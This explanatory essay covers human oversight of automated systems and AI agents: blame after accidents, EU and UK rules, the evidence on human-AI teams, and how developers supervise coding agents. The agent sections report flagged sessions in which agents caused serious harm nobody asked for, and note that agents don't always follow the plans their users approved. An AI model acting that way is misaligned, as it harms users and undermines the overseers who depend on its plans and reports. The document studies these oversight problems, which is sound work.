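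There are good reasons to track overrides, though. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found in *Discretion in Hiring* that managers who more often went against the results of a job test ended up with worse hires. Overrides can also be unfair. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a lenient bail recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. An airline that let its agents waive document checks without a record would soon have to worry about favours and bribes.

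In the visa example, the manager counts only one kind of mistake. A fairer system would review a random sample of cases in which the agent accepted the machine's answer, along with a sample of her overrides, and judge both by what she could have known at the time. These audits take time, but the employer needs them anyway to find silent errors.

### The moral crumple zone

Workers who rarely dare to override a machine can still be blamed for failing to stop it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it, and so protects the system's reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

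One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained out. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

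The operators thought there was too much water in the reactor and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But they had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen to keep the plant running.

Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also identified systemic problems, but wrote that it would have been a minor incident without the human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the blame didn't extend to the people who had designed the control room, cut corners on maintenance or regulated the plant. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France 447.

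She argues that the operator had little control and received more than a fair share of the blame. These claims need separate evidence, and two famous accidents can't show how often both are true. Investigators also don't always focus on the nearest person. The official report on the Birmingham flight traced the wrong weight to the airline's software, although the pilots had accepted the load sheet.

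### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The NTSB published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It alternately classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second because Uber had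 added a delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking. The warning to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Nobody could have responded to that warning in time, but Vasquez was supposed to watch for problems without waiting for a warning. A camera in the car showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds, and for about a third of the trip. Her phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to it and was looking at work messages. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

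The NTSB also criticised Uber severely. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash, and managers seldom looked at the camera footage that would have revealed distracted operators. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

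In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Tempe fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had more control than the term implies, since she could have looked up and braked. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, without the second operator or working emergency brake that might have made up for a lapse. The investigators spread the blame accordingly, but the prosecutors charged only Vasquez, partly because one person's negligence is easier to prove in criminal law than a company's.

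### How potential jurors assign fault

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested whether ordinary people tend to blame the person who receives a handoff. He used an online platform to recruit Americans who were eligible for jury service.

In the first study, 30 people read 16 reports of accidents involving a partly self-driving car. In every report, the AI had told the driver to take over before the crash. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long he had been driving. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28.

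Avery repeated the study with the AI's developers at the other end of the scale, and then with the company that made the AI, in case people had thought it silly to blame software. The answers barely changed. In another version, with 35 people, he replaced "fault" with terms such as "blame", "proximate cause" and "legally liable", and again found no significant difference.

In a later study, participants read about a judge who followed an expert's recommendation and set bail at $40,000 instead of a more usual $5,000. The defendant couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Half read that the expert was an AI system, and half that it was a person. The table shows the average ratings. A score below 50 means participants put more of the fault on the person who received the handoff.

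| Handoff | Participants | Alternative to blaming the recipient | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI to driver | 30 | The AI | 12.5 |
| AI to driver | 30 | The AI's developers | 12.5 |
| AI to driver | 30 | The company | 15.4 |
| AI to judge | 65 | The AI | 37.6 |
| Human expert to judge | 65 | The human expert | 46.8 |
| AI to judge, repeated | About 40 | The AI | 38.3 |
| AI to judge, with an explanation of why handoffs are hard | About 40 | The AI | 49.4 |

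Avery calls this pattern *fumble bias*. He attributes it to people looking for someone capable of acting morally and finding only the human operator. Participants thought the AI much less capable of moral judgement than the judge, and they tended to assign less fault to whoever they thought less capable. But this link was weak, and an AI system differs from a human expert in many other ways.

The car studies don't prove that participants were biased, because nobody knows the right answer. In some of the reports, the driver had been at the wheel for half an hour or more when he crashed, so blaming him seems reasonable. The studies also lacked a comparison in which one person handed the car over to another.

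The bail study had that comparison, so it is better evidence. Participants assigned the judge about 9 points more of the fault when the same advice came from an AI system. The difference was real but modest, and the instructions in both versions made clear that the judge was ultimately responsible.

The effect of the explanation also calls for caution, because the explanation told participants outright that handoffs set the recipient up for failure, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected. Their ratings also varied more, and Avery suggests that the explanation may have led some people to blame the judge even more. Real jurors would hear from both sides' lawyers and argue with one another before deciding.

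*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) also supports the general finding, with experiments on hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. People put more blame on whichever one alone made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the human more. In the Tempe crash, both the driver and the car made mistakes, so a company in Uber's position may benefit from having a person in the car even if she fails to prevent the accident.

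### Responsibility with authority

Exempting operators from blame would be a mistake. Some are careless, and the threat of consequences probably makes others pay attention. An operator who knows she will have to answer for a decision also has a reason to refuse to go along with a bad one. For a passenger whom a machine has wrongly refused, a named employee who can review her case is much more useful than a company's general assurance that its system is fair.

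Airline captains have kept this kind of responsibility along with high pay and standing. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give her final authority over it. In an emergency, she may break any flight rule as far as the emergency requires, and she has to explain herself in writing only if the regulator asks. She has usually trained for the emergency too, although the Air France 447 crash showed how serious the gaps in that training can be.

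A remote agent for a driverless car may have a few seconds and a video picture to answer a yes-or-no question. An agent who answers wrongly, as the one in Austin did about the school bus, has made a mistake, but her share of the blame depends on whether she could have seen the picture clearly enough to answer, asked for a second opinion, or told the car to wait without hurting her performance figures.

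## Rules that require people to oversee AI decisions

*Human oversight* means arrangements by which people monitor an automated system and can correct, stop or overrule it. A worker who lacks the time, information or authority to correct the system is a poor safeguard and is easily blamed for its mistakes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems and will soon require organisations to give the people who oversee them training and authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts serious decisions that software makes alone.

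### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's high-risk category has two parts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing claims for public benefits and examining visa applications. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to stop the system safely.

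The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness is a weak remedy.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can drop this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are some of the areas where such systems are most likely to be used, so the exception could exempt much of what the rule would otherwise cover. An airport e-gate that only compares a traveller with her own passport doesn't count as remote identification.

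The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and tell the developer and the regulator. For the uses in Annex III, they must tell people that an AI system is making or helping to make decisions about them.

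Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a share of errors that overseers must catch, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, count operators' shifts and test them every year. An inspector enforcing the AI Act could easily check that overseers have training certificates, but would find it much harder to judge whether they notice mistakes. Gaube and colleagues warn that regulators have no established way to test compliance.

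The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them. *Article 14*, a page in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial edition of the Act, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The edition gives the same dates for Article 26.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that organisations must still provide safeguards in these cases, and that people are explicitly entitled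 under two of the exceptions to contest the decision with a human being.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls it the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. Uber's software had suspended drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, and had permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the software did this from 2018 to 2022 with no human review.

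Uber has appealed. According to *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres lautet*, a consultant's column in cash-online, the company considers the fine disproportionate and says that drivers could get a review. But a later review doesn't make an automated decision a human one, and a driver who gets his account back after three weeks has still lost three weeks' income.

A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person is involved before it is made. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a company relies heavily on it. So a bank clerk who confirms whatever the score implies may not legally have made a decision.

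The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, published some of the most detailed official guidance of 2026 on what makes human involvement *meaningful*. The guidance interprets British law, which has diverged from the EU's. In February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22 with rules that permit most automated decisions as long as organisations provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift away from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions. But British organisations still have to know which of their decisions are automated.

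The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for human review. The reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant facts. The review must take place before the decision takes effect, and for every person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain automated. Human involvement in designing the system doesn't count as review.

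This guidance may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* said that the consultation had closed on 29 May and that the final version would follow in the summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final version as forthcoming on 13 November. A code of practice that courts must take into account should follow in 2027.

The ICO has seen its criteria fail in practice. Most of the employers it spoke to about automated recruitment tools believed that their managers made the decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. She can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections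 as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. The same vacancy can therefore involve both human and automated decisions, depending on how the software rated each candidate.

EPIC, an American privacy group, fears that rules limited to solely automated decisions leave a loophole, because an organisation can have someone press a button while the software decides everything that matters. The ICO's criteria close this loophole in principle, but applying them requires finding out what the reviewer actually does, and a rejected candidate can't see whether anyone read her answers.

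The rules also give organisations an incentive to have a person review every case. The cases that the handover rule leaves to software are solely automated, so an EU organisation needs one of the three exceptions and a British one has to provide the safeguards. Having a person review every case avoids these requirements, but when errors are rare, this is the kind of checking that people do worst.

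### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials be free to overrule the software, and others required meaningful human input.

All these policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's bad output. Green argues that people largely can't. Automation bias leads them to accept wrong advice, and they also reject good advice or override the algorithm in ways that add their own biases. If he is right, a reviewer offers the public little protection.

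Green then argues that the rules do harm. The promise of human oversight gives people a false sense of security, which makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial system. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can avoid responsibility by blaming the reviewer, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

Suppose caseworkers refuse 5% of valid benefit claims. An agency replaces them with software that refuses 10%, and reviewers catch a fifth of those mistakes, which leaves 8%. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, the review requirement has cut wrong refusals from 10% to 8%. But if it bought the software only because the promise of review reassured politicians, the requirement has raised them from 5% to 8%.

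The evidence for automation bias is strong, but the claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human check. Uber, though a private company, deactivated drivers for years without any review, which suggests that some organisations don't need to make that promise. I find the claim most plausible for controversial public systems, where officials have to answer critics before they can buy the system.

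Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. According to Margondai and colleagues, Fink (2024) has since applied Green's criticism to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight without showing that people can provide it.

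### How well people and AI perform together

The broadest evidence on Green's claim about human ability is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the combination with whichever did better alone:

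g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

The full measure, Hedges' g, also has a small correction for experiments with few participants. A value of 0 means that combining them made no difference.

The average effect size (g) was −0.23, meaning that a person and software together did worse than the better of the two alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical combination performed at about the 41st percentile of what the better one achieved alone. But the combination did better than people working alone, with a g of 0.64. For example, if a caseworker is right 70% of the time, the software 90% and the two together 85%, the combination is more accurate than the caseworker but less accurate than the software.

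When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. This is a problem for oversight rules, since organisations often buy a system because it is more accurate than their staff.

Margondai and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used simple classifiers from before today's language models. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular workplace. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, a category which would include reviewing a benefit claim. Results were significantly better for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

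Studies of newer systems have found much the same pattern in medicine. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Another 2024 study, by Yu and colleagues, found that AI help improved some radiologists' work and worsened others', with no reliable way to predict which. To avoid this problem, Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing cases between people and AI instead of having both work on every case.

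Cui and colleagues (2025) found that AI tools helped 4,867 software developers complete 26% more tasks, with junior developers gaining the most. But in a 2025 trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues, 16 very experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools on projects they knew well, while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and the tools are now out of date, but the developers' misjudgement suggests that employers who ask overseers whether oversight works may get a wrong answer.

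These studies support Green's argument where a system is clearly more accurate than its reviewers and both judge the same information. They provide much less evidence about reviewers who know something the system doesn't. Most of them also measure average accuracy, whereas oversight is often meant to prevent a few disasters. For example, adding reviewers to software might raise the number of mistakes in 10,000 claims from 200 to 230, but the reviewers could still be worth having if they prevented most of the few mistakes that would leave a family homeless. An agency that justifies its reviewers this way should have to show that they prevent most of these serious mistakes.

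### The case for keeping people involved

One reply to Green is that a flawed system without reviewers may be worse than the same system with them. This is true in the benefits example once the agency has bought the software, since even weak review catches a fifth of the software's errors. But if a system's reviewers reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones, removing them would reduce errors.

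Another reply is that human review serves purposes besides accuracy. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) lists what an organisation must give someone after an automated decision: information about it, a chance to give their side, a review by a person who can change the outcome, and a way to contest the decision. The organisation normally has a month to respond.

Appeals also avoid one of the main weaknesses of routine checking, the rarity of errors. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims and 20 of those refusals are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 5% of the others do, the reviewer gets 59 appeals, of which 10 are justified. About one in six of the cases she reviews is then an error, instead of one in fifty. Claimants can also send her documents that the software never had, and a person is most likely to improve on the software's decision when she has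 such information. But ten wrongly refused people never appeal, and they may be the ones who are ill, frightened or unable to understand the letter.

Many people also believe that someone facing a serious decision deserves a hearing from a person who can understand her reasons, even if hearings don't make decisions more accurate. This is a moral claim, so a meta-analysis can't refute it. But it doesn't justify token review, because a claimant hasn't had a hearing if nobody reads her letter.

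The last reply is that better design can make people better overseers. Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models argue for opposing answers before judges who knew less than the models did, and the judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. In later tests by Kenton and colleagues, the gains shrank or vanished when the judges weren't at that disadvantage.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to grade too generously. They also wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its marks, to contribute something meaningful,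 and to talk to other overseers.

This was a small design exercise that collected opinions and paper prototypes, so it can't show that its designs would catch more errors. But it illustrates how an organisation can appoint qualified people and still give them an impossible task.

### Five conditions that an organisation can test

Recent frameworks give fairly similar accounts of what an overseer needs. According to Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, she must know enough to recognise a risk, have the power to reduce it, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and intend to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues ask whether she has the right information, can notice and interpret it, is able to act, and has a useful action available in time. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

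These ideas reduce to five conditions, each of which an employer can check:

| Condition | A practical test |
| --- | --- |
| Independent information | Can she discover from the original documents that the system's summary is wrong? |
| Competence | How often is she right about a sample of cases when she works without the system? |
| Time | Does she catch fewer errors when her caseload rises? |
| Authority | Can she change the decision before it takes effect, and how often does a manager reverse her? |
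| Motive | Does a wrong approval of the system's output cost her as much as a wrong override? |

The number of overrides alone is a poor test of human oversight. The cash-online column advises companies to worry if people almost never correct the software. But if the software is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer overrides it in 1% of cases, and someone who overrides at random could do so just as often. To tell the two apart, the employer has to know which decisions were wrong. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors and measuring how many of them reviewers find. They also want regulators to set standards for detecting errors and maintaining competence, instead of just requiring a person to be present.

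Neither framework comes with proof that organisations using it catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues applied theirs to examples from hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, this revealed a risk that each of two overseers would leave a problem to the other. The two-person check in the AI Act could fail in the same way if the second person sees that the first has already approved a match.

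Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from those who look for patterns across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system. A caseworker who sees only a few claimants from one group may never notice that the software refuses that group too often, while an analyst with a month of decisions might notice it quickly.

### A benefit claim with two kinds of review

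Suppose a city uses AI to assess claims for help with rent. A claimant qualifies if her average monthly income over three months is below €1,500. Her bank statements show €1,400, €1,400 and €2,000, an average of €1,600, so the software recommends refusal. But €600 of the last payment was back pay for work she did the year before, and the scheme doesn't count such back pay as income. Without it, her average is €1,400 and she qualifies.

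In one version of this office, the reviewer sees a red label and the words "income above limit". She could open the bank statements, but she has three minutes per case. Her manager counts the cases she closes, and she has to justify an override in writing but not a confirmation. She may be an expert on the scheme's rules, but she confirms the refusal, and the city records that a qualified official approved it.

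In the other version, the reviewer has 25 minutes and starts with the claimant's documents. She notices one payment is much larger than the others, knows back pay might explain it, and asks the claimant for a payslip. No refusal goes out while she waits. When the payslip arrives, she approves the claim herself and records why. Her manager later checks a random sample of her decisions, including cases where she agreed with the software.

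The city could tell these reviews apart, without harming real claimants, by inserting fictional claims in which the software's summary contradicts the documents. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't catch the contradiction. If a reviewer gets 20 of these claims and misses the error in every one, she very probably catches fewer than 14% of such errors in real claims too.

Proper review takes much more staff time. If the software recommends 200 refusals a week, checking them takes 10 hours at three minutes each, or 83 hours at 25 minutes each. Those 83 hours would occupy nearly three full-time reviewers if each spends 30 hours a week on cases.

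A city that can pay for only 10 hours of review would do better to admit that its refusals are automated, if the law allows it, and spend the time where it helps most. At the appeal rate in the earlier example, 200 refusals would produce about 12 appeals, which would take five hours to review properly. The reviewer could spend the other five hours checking a random sample of 12 refusals that nobody appealed.

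## People supervising AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. Programmers were the first to use agents widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public interface. Most of the evidence on supervising agents therefore concerns programmers. They are better placed to supervise an agent than a benefits reviewer with three minutes per case, because they usually understand the work and can discard the agent's output. If programmers struggle to supervise agents, people in other jobs will probably struggle more.

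### What supervisors do

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair the airline software that registered women with the title "Miss" as children. She describes the fault and the result she wants. The agent searches the code, edits files and runs tests. Before it runs a command that might do damage, it may stop to ask her permission. She can watch its actions and interrupt it at any time. When it finishes, she or a colleague reviews the changes before they go into the live system.

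For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about supervising AI agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a conflicting one hours later.

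The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the pieces of work were small and the agent finished them quickly. When developers did notice trouble, they often noticed it from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent midway didn't work well. One developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

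The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. It was harder than reviewing their own code, and one developer spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. If the agent then fixed a mistake, the developer had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

Developers took four shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They accepted code that passed its tests. They skimmed the agent's summary and function names. When they didn't know a subject, they trusted the agent. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said they "looked legit".

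Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair, since nobody can read everything. But each has a weakness. Agents don't always follow their plans. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a programmer who believed that "Miss" meant a girl would have written a test that the faulty airline software passed. Developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check its work least where they are least able to notice a mistake.

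Developers supervised agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent work freely on demonstrations that nobody would use afterwards.

The interviews show which shortcuts developers take but not how many errors get through as a result. They are also somewhat dated, because the developers gave agents small tasks, whereas people now leave agents running for hours.

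### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. The best data on it come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The company's figures here are all self-reported, and it published most of them to support replacing permission requests with an automated check called auto mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude, the company's AI model, presented for approval. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and plans probably deserve rejection more often. But plans are also easier to judge than isolated commands, and they arrive when users are thinking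 about what they want.

Planted errors are a better test of human supervision. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

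Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Mackworth found a similar decline among people watching for submarines, though the testers' decline may be due more to habit than to tiredness.

Human review would have added little to the automated check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode let through. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

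The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer guarding her employer's database might check more carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps is unsafe. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and points out that auto mode still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

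Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Many users were already bypassing the permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that allowed almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. A milder safeguard that people leave on protects them more than one so irritating that they disable it.

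In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its other apps. For these users, supervision is becoming less about approving individual commands and more about interrupting the agent and reviewing its work.

### Interruptions and questions

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users did so in more than 40% after 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of *turns* (the stretches of work between one human message and the next) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

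Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. It may instead mean only that they are catching the same mistakes in a different way. Users who approve every action can reject a bad one without interrupting, but once they stop approving each action, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

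The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These stops are declared exceptions, as when an app can't read a visa. In 35% of its stops, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches. But it can ask only about problems it detects, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments.

### More code than people can review

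When AI agents run for longer, people have more work to review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

The most detailed evidence of this pressure comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The average rose from 21.2 changes a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

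AI may not account for the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it, and some of the rise occurred across the whole company. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that adopting AI and continuing to use it multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

The number of code changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer probably had more than twice as much code to read.

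The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Nearly all of this decline was in reviews with a written comment, which fell from about 39% of changes to about 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half. Meanwhile, the share of changes that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

It is less clear whether quality suffered. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals don't reveal faults that nobody has noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. If quality did hold up, the data can't show whether the AI reviewers caught what people missed or the lost human reviews had been catching little.

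Reviews have become less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests it comes from a few prolific people. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of change, including those with no detectable AI involvement.

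Reviewing code is only part of the work for people who run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day worked by its research staff. Before June, agents had worked less than the staff did.

Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of these agents' successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help, because some people may have intervened because they changed their minds, not to correct the agent.

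Waymo has one remote assistant on duty for about 43 cars, but each request from a car takes seconds to answer and needs little background. An agent several hours into a research task needs help from someone who knows what it is trying to do. A researcher supervising four agents that each need 15 minutes of attention an hour would have no time left to review their work.

### Whether supervising agents weakens the supervisor

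*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities a supervisor needs. An agent produces actions and explanations faster than the supervisor can read them, so she relies on shortcuts and approves actions out of habit. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at it, and so becomes worse at judging it.

Supervising AI agents may also create a feedback loop, because developers train AI systems partly on people's approval. A tired supervisor is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training on those approvals could produce more such summaries, which would make careful review even less likely.

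Much of this argument draws on research into earlier kinds of automation, including Bainbridge's ironies, automation bias and the loss of situation awareness. Other evidence comes from chatbots. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite an early study in which people who wrote essays with an AI system showed reduced brain connectivity. But writing an essay isn't the same as supervising an agent, and reduced brain connectivity doesn't show that someone has become worse at spotting errors.

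There is less direct evidence on agents. It consists mainly of interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues, and developers' own accounts of tedious approvals. Anthropic's experiment measured a decline, but only within a single session, and the decline could disappear after a night's sleep. Shen and Tamkin's experiment found that programmers who learned with AI help scored worse on debugging, but it tested beginners over less than an hour.

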